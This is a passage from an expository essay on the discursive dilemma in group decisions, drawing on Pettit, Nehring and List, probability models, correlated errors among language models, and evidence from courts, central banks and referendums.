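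In the employees' case, the conflict involves all four votes. Reversing the unanimous refusal would overrule three people, while reversing any one premise would overrule only two. But each employee rejects a different premise, so they may all agree to keep the pay rise without agreeing on what to put in the minutes. The wording could matter later, because if the minutes record that the danger isn't serious, the company may use that finding to cut other precautions. Pettit also suggests that a committee could list the consistent combinations of answers and let the members choose among them. That wouldn't settle the matter straight away here, since each employee would favor a different combination.

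If nobody gives way, Pettit accepts that the group has failed and may have to dissolve. The procedure also reveals a conflict only if the members vote on the subgoal itself. A chairperson who derives the subgoal from the premises and carries on will never find one. When trustees vote on ends and planners vote on means, someone has to combine the two results and ask everyone about the subgoal that follows.

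### Shared self-interest and shared responsibility

Nehring thinks that if the members reconsider and still accept the premises but reject the conclusion, the right decision depends on whose interests are at stake. In his investment example, two partners each gave the venture a 9% chance of success for opposite reasons, and averaging their estimates for the two events raised the figure to 25%, enough to justify investing. The partners will share any profit or loss, and both expect a loss. Nehring calls this a case of *shared self-interest* and argues that their unanimous refusal should prevail.

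Nehring's argument assumes that the partners know each other's judgments and have finished discussing them. Anyone who then insists that 25% is the right figure is telling both partners that, given everything they know, they ought to believe something they don't. Nehring regards this as paternalism and gives two defenses against it. The pluralist defense is that people can disagree without anyone being irrational, so there may be no mistake to correct. The liberal defense is that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. He expects most economists to side with the partners, but cites Gilboa and colleagues as an exception.

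Among self-interested members, reasons might still justify a decision that only a minority favors, if the minority's position has better support. But Nehring sees no point in using reasons to overrule everybody, since there is "no need for legitimation without contestation".

He then changes the example to one of *shared responsibility*, in which the two people are trustees investing money that a child has inherited. The trustees have no legitimate stake of their own, so their wish not to invest carries no weight in itself, and their judgments matter only as information. They also can't claim a right to make mistakes with someone else's money.

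Both trustees believe that the chance of success is 9%, but Nehring argues that this doesn't make their information unanimous, because each of them reached the figure by multiplying two estimates and it contains nothing that the estimates don't. This holds if the two questions are *epistemically independent*, meaning that evidence on one has no bearing on the other. In that case, he argues, it shouldn't matter which trustee gave which estimate, and the group may rightly invest.

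A short calculation shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that for each event only one of the two trustees has the right probability, and each trustee is equally likely to be the one who does. If being right about the first event doesn't make a trustee more likely to be right about the second, there are four equally likely cases.

| Who is right about the first event | Who is right about the second event | Chance that both events happen |
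|---|---|---|
| Trustee 1 (90%) | Trustee 1 (10%) | 9% |
| Trustee 1 (90%) | Trustee 2 (90%) | 81% |
| Trustee 2 (10%) | Trustee 1 (10%) | 1% |
| Trustee 2 (10%) | Trustee 2 (90%) | 9% |

The average is 25%, the same as the group's figure. But if one trustee is right about both events, the chance of success is 9%, whichever trustee it is. If r is the probability that the same trustee is right about both, the chance of success is 41% minus r times 32%. The investment needs a chance above 10%, so the trustees should go ahead unless r is at least 97%. If it paid back only five times the outlay, it would need a 20% chance, and they should refuse once r reached about 66%. Nehring's conclusion is therefore fairly safe for his own numbers but not for investments with lower returns.

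The assumption might fail for several reasons. Nehring notes that if people aren't fully rational, a trustee's answers on one question may be evidence of their reliability on another. A trustee might also have evidence about the combination, such as a record of similar ventures that failed although each part had looked sound. Nehring points out that such a trustee shouldn't treat the two events as independent.

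The assumption is harder to defend when one premise is an end and the other a means-end belief. As the case of the old don showed, what an end requires can be a reason to give it up. If the charity's trustees approved the clinic because they expected donations to pay for it, the planners' finding is directly relevant to their vote, so the two premises aren't independent. Nehring's argument fits better when the members disagree only about facts and the end doesn't depend on the cost, as when an outside authority has fixed the end.

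Nehring also assumes that everyone knows what everyone else knows. Without this assumption, a unanimous refusal may deserve little weight, even among people who act only for themselves. Suppose three partners start by giving a project a 50% chance of success, and each then privately finds an independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the project will succeed as if it will fail. Each now puts the chance at 67%, so if they need more than 80%, all three refuse. Their combined evidence is eight times as likely if the project will succeed, which raises the chance to 89%, so they would all accept if they shared what they had found. Groups that divide questions among specialists usually do so because the specialists know different things, so their members should share what they know before anyone gives their agreement much weight.

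Nehring acknowledges that his view has a paradoxical consequence. If only one of the two people were a trustee, she would rightly follow her own estimate of 9% and decline to invest. If both are trustees, they should invest, even though the evidence and opinions are the same. Nehring takes this to mean that a group with a shared responsibility is an agent in its own right, which can't be reduced to its members. A sceptic could instead doubt the argument, since the child might well ask why adding a second trustee who also expects to lose the money makes an imprudent investment prudent.

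Under Nehring's distinction, the employees should keep their pay rise, because the money and the danger are both theirs. A court is closer to the trustees. The charity's members act mainly for their patients, so their dislike of debt doesn't count in itself, but a member who had personally guaranteed the loan would have a personal interest. Nehring leaves such mixed cases open.

### Whose subgoal it is, and who answers for it

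If a group does go ahead, the subgoal may not belong to anyone. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that attributing an attitude to a group is an indirect way of attributing it to all or most of its members. By that standard, the employees intend to keep their money, whatever the chairperson announces. They also have no shared intention, in Bratman's sense, to give up the pay rise, since that would require each of them to intend that they give it up together.

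Pettit objects that attitudes tied so closely to the members' current views can be inconsistent from one month to the next, and that we expect more unity from anything with a mind. He sees no good reason to deny that a group's judgments and intentions are real if they fit together over time and guide what it does. On his view, the employees' group therefore intends the sacrifice before any employee does, and the members then form their own intentions in order to carry out the group's.

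Bratman has since offered an account with less demanding assumptions in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, which treats an institution's intentions as outputs of its rules of procedure. These intentions don't require a matching shared intention or an institution with a rich mind of its own, so the employees' sacrifice could be both an output and an intention. Roth (2023), reviewing the book in which Bratman develops the theory, describes such intentions as "decoupled from reasons". Another review essay, *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism*, reports Bratman's claim that institutions can act for no reason at all, and argues that a morally accountable one will avoid doing so.

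An instrumental subgoal can't be quite so detached, because by definition the group pursues it for the sake of something else. Pettit's account suggests a way to tell whether a group really has one. He thinks an agent must be able to adjust its behavior to its purposes as circumstances change. Suppose a donor offers to pay for the whole clinic. If the charity then cancels the loan, borrowing really was a subgoal, pursued for the clinic's sake. If its finance office borrows anyway because the resolution is still in force, the loan was only a result of the charity's procedure.

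It may also be hard to find anyone to blame for a result nobody wanted. Duijf and Van De Putte describe a debate about *responsibility voids*, which are group decisions for which no member is responsible. David Copp, Pettit, and List and Pettit have argued that the discursive dilemma can produce such voids. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees have argued that it can't, if voting untruthfully counts as an option the members had.

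The proviso matters in the employees' case because any of them could have stopped the sacrifice by switching a yes to a no, but only by misreporting a belief. In a larger group, even one member's misreporting may not be enough. If nine employees split into three blocs of three, each rejecting a different premise, every premise passes six to three, and no single employee could change the result by voting differently.

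Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, in a large class of situations, procedures without a dictator can rule out voids only by allowing *fragmentation*, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. Among the employees, A and C would be responsible for the finding that the danger was serious, B and C for the finding that the measure would work, and A and B for the finding that the loss was bearable, but none of them would be responsible for the combination. Similarly, the charity's trustees could be responsible for the clinic and its planners for the finding that it needs a loan, while neither body is responsible for the decision to borrow.

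Pettit argues that the group itself is responsible, since it can make commitments and others can hold it to them. List builds on this view, borrowing Pettit's phrase "fitness to be held responsible". But a group can act only through its members, and Pettit thinks each member still chooses whether to act in its name. A treasurer who voted against every premise is responsible for signing the loan, though not for the charity's decision to borrow.

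## Calculations of how often the result would arise

A simple model gives a first answer to how often a group would accept every premise for a subgoal that all its members reject. Suppose each member accepts each premise with probability p, independently across members and premises. The group adopts the subgoal only if every premise passes. The percentages below illustrate how the result behaves under these assumptions. They don't measure how often it arises in real groups.

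### Three members and three premises

Three members voting on three premises give nine yes-or-no answers, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, all equally likely if p is one half. A premise passes if at most one member votes no, which happens in 4 of the 8 possible votes on it, so all three premises pass in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. In those 64 cases, nobody endorses the subgoal only if each member rejects a different premise, as Pettit's employees did. Any of the three members could reject the first premise and either of the others could reject the second, which leaves one member for the third. This gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 cases, or 1.2% of all combinations and 9.4% of those in which the group adopts the subgoal.

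For other values of p, a premise passes with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which equals p²(3 − 2p). The chance that one particular member is the only opponent is p²(1 − p). Dividing the second by the first and multiplying over the three premises gives the share of adopted subgoals that nobody endorses:

6 × [(1 − p)/(3 − 2p)]³.

| p | Group adopts the subgoal | Share of adopted subgoals that nobody endorses | Adopted and endorsed by nobody, as a share of all votes |
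|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.6 | 27.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | 71.9% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.9 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The last column peaks at 2% when p is two thirds. The milder case, in which at least two of the three members refuse the subgoal, is much more common. It accounts for 42 of the 64 adoptions when p is one half and 28% of adoptions when p is 0.8.

### One premise per member

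Now suppose K members each decide one of K premises for the whole group. The group adopts the subgoal if each member accepts their own premise. Given that they all do, a member endorses the subgoal only if they also accept the other K − 1 premises, which has probability p^(K−1). The share of adopted subgoals that nobody endorses is therefore

(1 − p^(K−1))^K.

With two premises and p = 0.8, this is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The table compares it with the share for an equally large group where everyone votes on everything and each premise needs a strict majority.

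| Members and premises (p = 0.8) | Divided roles: adopted | Divided roles: share nobody endorses | Everyone votes: adopted | Everyone votes: share nobody endorses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 4.0% | 41% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 4.7% | 72% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 33% | 7.2% | 74% | 6.5% |
| 10 | 11% | 23.7% | 72% | 25.8% |

Having every member vote on every premise helps most when there are few premises. With two, the group can't adopt a subgoal that no member accepts, because at least one member must belong to both majorities. With ten, this method does slightly worse than dividing the premises among members. Few members accept all ten under either arrangement, but a member who decides a premise alone has accepted at least that one.

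### What this means for long plans

As a plan gets longer, p^(K−1) shrinks towards zero, and the share of adopted plans that nobody endorses approaches 100%. With p = 0.8 and twenty premises, that share is 75%. So if ten specialists have each approved their own part of a plan, that is weak evidence that any of them would approve the whole.

At higher acceptance rates, it takes many more premises for the problem to become common. At p = 0.9, the share falls from 1% for two premises to 0.5% for five, then rises to only 0.7% for ten and 5% for twenty.

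Under divided roles, longer plans also fail more often, since any specialist can block them. At p = 0.8, the chance that a proposal is both adopted and endorsed by nobody stays between 2.3% and 2.6% for every length from two premises to ten. Length matters much more if the group keeps redrafting a plan until every specialist approves. If each draft amounts to a fresh set of judgments, the group always adopts a plan eventually, and with ten premises the chance that nobody endorses it is 24%.

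Considering more proposals also raises the chance of this result. At a rate of 2.5% per proposal, a group that considered a hundred unrelated proposals would have about a 92% chance of adopting at least one subgoal that none of its members endorsed.

### Large groups

When everyone votes, the more members there are, the less likely they are all to reject an adopted subgoal. With three premises, each accepted by a given member with probability p = 0.5, the share of adopted subgoals that no member endorses falls from 9.4% for three members to 6.6% for five, 4.2% for seven and 2.7% for nine. A member accepts all K premises with probability p^K, so all n members reject the subgoal with probability (1 − p^K)^n. With three premises and p = 0.5, this is about 1.4 in a million for 101 members, and the probability can only be lower when every premise has passed.

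Refusal by a majority behaves in the opposite way. In a large group, close to a fraction p of members will accept any one premise, and close to p^K will accept all of them. If p is above 0.5 but p^K is below it, every premise passes and most members still refuse the subgoal. This happens when p is between 0.5 and 0.5^(1/K). The upper limit is 0.71 for two premises, 0.79 for three, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten.

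Suppose a group of 101 members votes on three premises, and each member accepts each premise independently with probability p = 0.6. The group adopts the subgoal about 94% of the time, and on average 78% of its members refuse it. The chance that all of them refuse it is about two in a hundred billion.

### List's results and later models

The main work on these probabilities concerns cases where a majority rejects the subgoal. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, considers groups that vote on two premises and a conclusion that requires both. A revised version appeared in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*. List gives each member the same probabilities of accepting both premises, only the first, only the second or neither, and assumes that members judge independently, though a member's answers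 on the two premises may be related. The table shows how often majorities accept both premises but reject the conclusion.

| Both / first only / second only / neither | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,501 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.26 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 9.8% | 23.7% | 33.6% | 61.0% |
| 0.24 / 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.24 | 9.7% | 21.4% | 23.8% | 16.8% |
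| 0.55 / 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.05 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.01 | 21.6% | 61.9% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

The 9.4% in the first row is 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes by three people on two premises. In each of those 6, one member endorses the conclusion. The earlier figure for unanimous refusal is the same only by coincidence.

The first three rows assume almost the same probabilities but give very different results as the group grows. In the second row the frequency rises towards 100%, while in the third it eventually falls to zero because slightly fewer than half the members can be expected to accept the second premise. The limit of 25% holds only if all four combinations are exactly equally likely. List also averages over every possible set of four probabilities, treating each set as equally plausible, and gets 12.5% for large groups. On the same two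 assumptions, Condorcet cycles, in which majorities rank three candidates in a circle, are less frequent, at 8.8% and 6.25%.

List then interprets p as competence, the chance that a member judges a premise correctly. If all the premises are true and p lies in the range given above, a large group will almost certainly accept the premises while most of its members reject the conclusion. If any premise is false, the group will almost certainly reject that premise, so no conflict arises. A large group in conflict is therefore usually right about the premises, and its majority is wrong to reject the conclusion. This interpretation is hard to apply to ends because it requires a correct answer about whether the end is worth pursuing.

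Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, dropped the assumption that all members have the same probabilities. They let an imaginary adversary assign each member a set of probabilities from a given menu, so that members' tendencies can be related in any way, and then added independent noise to each member's answers. They proved that as the group size n grows, the highest frequency of the paradox that the adversary can achieve is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some fixed level. The same four cases apply to the lowest frequency. Their result covers any number of premises, any quotas and any rule linking the premises to the conclusion.

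Three examples were checked with a million simulated votes for each assignment of probabilities. When every member had a 64% or 70% chance of accepting both premises, the probability of conflict fell exponentially toward zero as the group grew. The conflict persisted at every group size above one when members were equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither, and also when each combination except "neither" had a 32% chance.

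Liu and Xia's theorem also assumes that every member has at least some minimum chance, ε, of giving any combination of answers. Unanimous refusal is therefore rare in large groups that vote on everything, because the chance that none of the n members accepts every premise is at most (1 − ε)^n, provided the noise in their answers is independent.

Other probabilistic models address different questions. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) compares how often issue-by-issue and case-by-case voting wrongly accept or reject a conclusion. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014) replaces majority voting with agents who update their beliefs in response to other agents' views.

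### When judgments are not independent

Independence is the weakest assumption in these calculations. The formulas can easily include unequal values of p, but they need independence to multiply probabilities across members and premises, so a small error in each factor compounds. Dietrich and List point out that people who judge the same question have often talked to one another, seen the same evidence or worked under the same conditions. Holding these common causes fixed can restore independence, but then a member's competence varies with the circumstances, some of which mislead everyone.

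The direction of the error depends on which judgments are related. Some people accept every premise, and others reject every one. List notes that a strong link of this kind makes the conflict much less likely, and that the conflict disappears if each member gets either everything right or everything wrong. Suppose three members judge three premises with p = 0.8, and each member has a 40% chance of giving the same answer to every premise and otherwise judges each one separately. The share of adopted subgoals that no member endorses then falls from 1.7% to about 0.4%.

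Agreement between members also lowers the share. Suppose instead that on each premise there is a 40% chance that all members give the same answer, and that otherwise they judge it independently. The share again falls to about 0.4%. With divided roles, it falls from 4% to 1.4% for two premises and from 24% to 4% for ten. When members object to the same premise, the group tends to reject it and so does not reach the subgoal.

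AI models trained on similar data are likely to be related in this second way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, k judges with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2. The figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A group of similar models is thus less likely to adopt a subgoal that no member endorses, but more likely to endorse a bad one unanimously.

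Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

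A correlation alone doesn't determine how much the figures change. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated answers from the same model have almost unrelated errors once that model's average error on each question is removed. But the average errors of different models have a correlation of about 0.65, because the models tend to go wrong on the same questions. This suggests giving each premise its own p instead of using one average. If each premise has a 60% chance of being accepted by everybody and a 40% chance of having a p of 0.5, the average is still 0.8, but the share for three members and three premises drops to 0.15%. All four studies used questions with a reference answer, so they don't show how closely models would agree about which ends to pursue.

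Specialization can raise the figures because it gives members different objections. Suppose each of three members accepts one premise only half the time and the other two 95% of the time, and no two members doubt the same premise. The average acceptance rate is again 0.8. If every member votes on every premise, 10.8% of the adopted subgoals have no member's endorsement, about six times the figure for interchangeable members.

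When members divide the decisions between them, the frequency of the result depends heavily on who decides what. Suppose two members each decide one premise, and each accepts that premise 95% of the time and the other member's premise 65% of the time. Then 12% of the subgoals they adopt are endorsed by neither. An example would be a charity whose trustees decide on the clinic and are keen on it but doubt the loan, while its planners decide on the loan and are keen on it but doubt the clinic. If each member instead decides the premise they are more inclined to doubt, the figure is 0.25%.

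## Experiments and records from human groups

None of the research on human groups clearly documents a group adopting a means that every member refused. Several studies cover the milder case, in which only a majority refused. They also show how people, courts and central banks behave when a vote on the premises and a vote on the conclusion produce different results.

### Asking people which procedure they prefer

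The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon was one of the first to test how people respond to the discursive dilemma. In his experiment, reported in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), 1,092 people read about seven administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new post that called for someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators thought she was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. She would get the post if the administrators voted on each criterion separately, but not if they voted on the whole profile. The participants saw the two procedures side by side and marked on a five-point scale which they agreed with more.

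Bonnefon varied two details of the story. The post was either highly sought after or one that nobody wanted, and for some participants the second criterion was strong experience in managing teams, which young people rarely have. The table shows the share of participants who preferred separate votes on the criteria.

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Post that nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
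| Much-coveted post | 50% | 52% |

People were more willing to let the criteria decide when doing so would benefit the employee, but this effect was small. The attractiveness of the post accounted for 1.5% of the variation in participants' preferences, while their ratings of simplicity accounted for about 16%. Most participants found a single vote on the profile simpler. The questionnaire always described that vote first, which may have biased participants toward it.

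In a second study, reported in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) showed the same people the same votes twice, with different labels. Seven experts had judged whether an employee was competent and whether he was motivated. Again, four judged him competent, four judged him motivated, and two judged him both. Of 260 participants, 61% followed the separate votes and concluded that he was both. When the labels were "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45% followed the separate votes.

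Another 244 people had to decide whether an employee was competent *or* motivated. Three of seven experts accepted each description, but five accepted at least one. 57% of participants followed the vote on the whole statement, and 44% did so when the labels were negative. In both experiments, participants leaned towards whichever procedure favored the employee. Bonnefon suggests that they were trying to avoid the mistake that seemed worse, such as wrongly calling somebody incompetent, but he can't tell whether they did this deliberately. If they didn't, anyone who controls the wording of a question could steer a group towards the procedure that suits them.

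These experiments all concern majority refusal or its mirror image. Adding a third criterion would allow a test of unanimous refusal with the same seven experts. Suppose three of them reject only the first criterion, two only the second and two only the third. The criteria then pass by 4 to 3, 5 to 2 and 5 to 2, although no expert thinks the candidate suitable. The test would show how many participants would still let the criteria decide.

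Bonnefon's participants were also judging other people's votes. Mock juries are closer to real group decisions, and *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011) reviews two studies of them. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983) found that juries that began with the facts of the case worked more carefully and were more satisfied than juries that began with the verdict. Kameda (1991) found that people who had disagreed with their group's verdict accepted it more readily, and changed their minds more, if the group had discussed the case issue by issue. If planning groups behave the same way, a subgoal that every member would have refused at the start may have gained some supporters by the time the group has settled its premises.

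The review also mentions that many people couldn't apply the premise-based procedure correctly when Bonnefon was trying out his materials, even when he asked them to. Members of a real group may likewise fail to see what their separate votes commit them to.

In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, de Clippel and Eliaz (2013) prove that when people all want the same thing and each has some unreliable information about the premises, voting on the premises makes better use of that information than voting on the outcome. This holds for groups of any finite size, although the advantage is generally marginal in large ones. The papers that build on theirs are also mostly theoretical, and none appears to test the two procedures in a laboratory with real stakes.

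### The Supreme Court's reasons

US Supreme Court justices publish their reasons as well as their votes, so outsiders can see when the Court's decision conflicts with the majority view on the legal grounds for it. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue people from the states in federal court. Three of the five relied on one ground and two on another, and a majority of the Court rejected each ground. The Court would have struck down the law if it had voted on each ground separately.

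The Court votes on the outcome, and *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* notes that in every such case lawyers have treated the outcome the majority wanted as the Court's decision. The Court's reasons have caused more disagreement. After *Tidewater*, some lower courts followed the votes on the issues and others followed the result.

The study uses later citations to test whether the Court's premises have authority of their own. It examines cases in which a majority agreed on a legal holding but derived it from different premises, none of which had majority support. List and Pettit think that a group facing this kind of conflict can still act as a rational agent. By the study's reasoning, later judges who saw the Court as such an agent would treat the premises as no less authoritative than the holding, while judges who simply counted votes would give the holding more weight.

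Such cases are rare. An existing catalog of 146 dilemmas from 1946 to 2010 contained five of them, and a search with an OpenAI model, checked by hand, brought the total to 16. Two were too recent to have usable citation records, which left 14. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5, classified each later reference to a holding or premise as positive, negative or neutral. The study excluded the neutral references and compared the average scores within each case.

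| Majority holding compared with | Holding scored higher | Tie | Holding scored lower | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise of the justices who announced the judgment | 9 cases | 2 | 3 | 0.034 |
| Premise of the justices who agreed for another reason | 11 cases | 1 | 2 | 0.030 |

Both differences are statistically significant on a test that takes their size into account. On a simple count of wins and losses, the first is not significant (p = 0.073), and the holding beat both premises in only 7 of the 14 cases. The differences are also small. If a positive reference scores 1 and a negative one −1, a gap of 0.034 means fewer than two extra positive references in every hundred. A few mistakes by GPT-5 could therefore matter.

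The study concludes that the Court's dilemmas give us no reason to think it has a mind of its own, because later judges defer to what a majority of its members held. That seems too strong. The result counts against the idea that a premise becomes the Court's own view merely because the Court's decision depends on it. But Pettit's main examples are groups that have accepted their premises by majority vote and let those premises settle what to do. The premises in these 14 cases never won a majority, and the Court doesn't derive its judgments from premises. The citations are therefore little evidence about whether Pettit's employees, who did pass all three of their premises, intend to give up their pay rise.

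In each case, a majority of the justices supported the outcome, so the disagreement was between procedures. In *Burnham v. Superior Court* (1990), all the justices agreed on the result but not on why it was right. If the Court had acted only on grounds that a majority shared, it would have had no basis for a judgment that everyone wanted. Failing to reach that judgment would be the opposite of a group adopting a means that everyone refuses.

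### How monetary policy boards set interest rates

The government typically gives a central bank's board an end, such as inflation of 2%, and the board chooses an interest rate as the means. Board members often disagree about the state of the economy or how the economy works. In *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (2010), Claussen and Røisland, two central bank economists, ask when voting on these questions would lead to a different interest rate from voting directly on the rate.

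Their first example is a board of nine that follows the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates. With inflation on target at 2%, the rule sets the rate at 2% plus the neutral real rate plus half the output gap. The neutral real rate is the rate, after inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, and the output gap is how far output is above its sustainable level. Nobody can observe either one directly, so the members estimate both. When a group votes on a number by majority, the median estimate wins under standard assumptions.

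| | Members 1–3 | Members 4–6 | Members 7–9 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rate | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Output gap | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Preferred interest rate | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

A direct vote on the rate gives 4.5%. Separate votes on the two inputs give 2.0 and 0.0, which the rule converts to a rate of 4.0%. This is a case of majority refusal, because six of the nine members want a higher rate and the other three want exactly 4.0%.

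Claussen and Røisland prove that the two procedures can give different results if members disagree about at least two inputs. Disagreement about a single input can also be enough if raising that input sometimes raises the preferred interest rate and sometimes lowers it. In their main model, the only question about ends is how much the board should care about stable output compared with stable inflation. If members disagree only about that, the procedures always give the same result, but disagreement about a single means-end belief can be enough to make the results differ.

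That belief concerns how strongly inflation responds to economic activity, which economists call the slope of the Phillips curve. Suppose a shock pushes up inflation. If the slope is close to zero, raising the interest rate would reduce output and do almost nothing about inflation, so the board should barely raise it. If the slope is very steep, a small rise is enough. The best rise is largest when the slope is between these extremes. In the model, it is proportional to k/(k² + w), where k is the slope and w is the weight on stable output. The table gives an example with w = 0.25 and a shock of one percentage point, and assumes that each point on the interest rate lowers output by one point.

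| | Estimated slope | Preferred rise in the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Member 3 | 2.0 | 0.47 |

A vote on the slope gives 0.5, which implies a rise of 1.00, while a vote on the rise gives 0.69. Member 2 is happy with 1.00, but the other two members aren't. When an odd number of members disagree about only one input, at least one of them holds the median estimate, so the rate that follows from it is always at least one member's choice.

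Member 1 can also get the result they want by claiming the slope is 1.25. That becomes the median estimate, and the formula turns it into a rise of 0.69. Claussen and Røisland point out that when members care only about the final rate, such misreporting can make a vote on premises produce the same rate as a direct vote. So a majority that foresees an unwelcome result may be able to avoid it if someone is willing to misstate their beliefs.

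Three disputed inputs are enough for every member to reject the result. Suppose the board also disagrees about where inflation is heading, and the Taylor rule adds 1.5 points to the interest rate for each point of expected inflation above 2%.

| | Neutral rate | Output gap | Expected inflation | Preferred interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1–3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Members 4–6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
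| Members 7–9 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Median | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Each bloc sees one reason to raise the rate, but the other two blocs outvote it on that reason. The median inputs give a rate of 4.0%, one percentage point below what any member wants.

Claussen and Røisland also simulated 100,000 sets of judgments for each kind of disagreement. When members disagreed about two shocks to the economy, the procedures gave different interest rates in more than two thirds of the simulated meetings, counting differences of any size. If the members' estimates are independent and finely graded, the procedures can agree only when the same person has the median estimate of both shocks. That happens one time in n on a board of n members, so on a board of nine the procedures would differ at least eight times in nine. Real boards usually move rates in quarter-point steps, which would hide many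 of these differences.

The two procedures performed equally well on average in those simulations. Voting on premises did better when members disagreed about how the economy works, except in some cases where they were overconfident about their estimates.

Claussen and Røisland report dissenting votes at about 60% of meetings at the Bank of England, 50% at the Bank of Japan and 34% at Sweden's Riksbank. The US Federal Reserve has far fewer formal dissents, but its members disagree about as often as the Bank of England's if we count disagreements voiced in discussion. These figures don't show whether a vote on premises would have changed the boards' decisions.

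In practice, central banks mix the two procedures. Claussen and Røisland (2015) write in *Monetary policy committees* that the Federal Reserve's committee discusses premises but decides by voting on the policy itself. The Bank of England and the Riksbank seem to use a partly premise-based procedure. Their committees first agree on the main elements of a published report on the economy. Each member then takes these as given, forms a view on the remaining questions, and votes on the interest rate. A former deputy governor of Norway's central bank has described its procedure as premise-based. These labels are rough, and Claussen and Røisland's earlier paper classed the Bank of England as conclusion-based because each member is personally accountable for their vote on the rate.

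The mixed procedure can produce minutes that hide unanimous opposition to the result. Suppose the nine members in the last table adopt the median estimates as their common forecast, and each then votes for the rate it implies. The minutes would record nine votes to none for 4.0%, even though no member's own estimates support a rate below 5.0%. Detecting this would require the estimates each member held before accepting the common forecast. The Federal Reserve publishes its members' individual forecasts, but it votes on the policy itself, so its records can't contain a case where a board's agreed premises committed it to a rate no member wanted.

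### Ballots on which nobody chose the winning combination

In November 1990, Californians voted on 28 propositions at once. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker (1998), in *The Paradox of Multiple Elections*, found that none of the 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters in their data was on the winning side of all 28.

This isn't surprising with so many propositions. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions can be answered in about 268 million ways, so 1.8 million voters could cover fewer than 1% of them. If each voter had a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority on each proposition, independently of the others, we would expect only about one voter to match all 28 results.

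The problem also arises with far fewer questions. When the US House of Representatives voted on the budget and on the North American Free Trade Agreement, only 18% of its members were on the winning side both times, according to Brams and colleagues. With three propositions, the winning outcome can be the least popular of the eight possible combinations. It can even have no supporters, as in the vote by Pettit's employees.

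But propositions on a ballot aren't premises of one argument. The employees had agreed that a single no was enough reason to refuse the sacrifice, so anyone who lost one vote also rejected the outcome. The California voters had no such rule, and no conclusion followed from the 28 results. A voter who lost on one proposition and won on the other 27 was probably very pleased with the overall result. The Los Angeles ballots therefore show only that no voter chose the winning combination. They don't show that every voter rejected it, or even that a majority would have preferred some alternative.

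To find out whether voters reject a package, we need to know how much they care about each part. The table gives a made-up example of what each of three voters would gain or lose from each of three projects.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −3 | +1 | +1 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| Library | +1 | −3 | +1 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
| Park | +1 | +1 | −3 | Passes, 2 to 1 |
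| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Each voter supports two of the projects, but all three would rather have none than the whole set. The package they all reject is not a means to an end, however. If each voter's gains and losses from the projects simply add up, such a unanimous rejection can't happen with only two projects, because at least one voter would be in both majorities.

Sometimes the value of one proposition depends on whether another passes. A town might want either a bridge or a ferry but have no use for both. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker observe in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?* that voters in a referendum can answer only yes or no on each proposition, so they can't ask for the ferry only if the bridge fails. Lacy and Niou (2000) show in *A Problem with Referendums* that majority voting on such linked questions may fail to select a package that would beat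 every other in a head-to-head vote. It may also select one that would lose to every other, or even one that is worse for the voters than all the alternatives. They give a real example of one of these failures from an internet vote.

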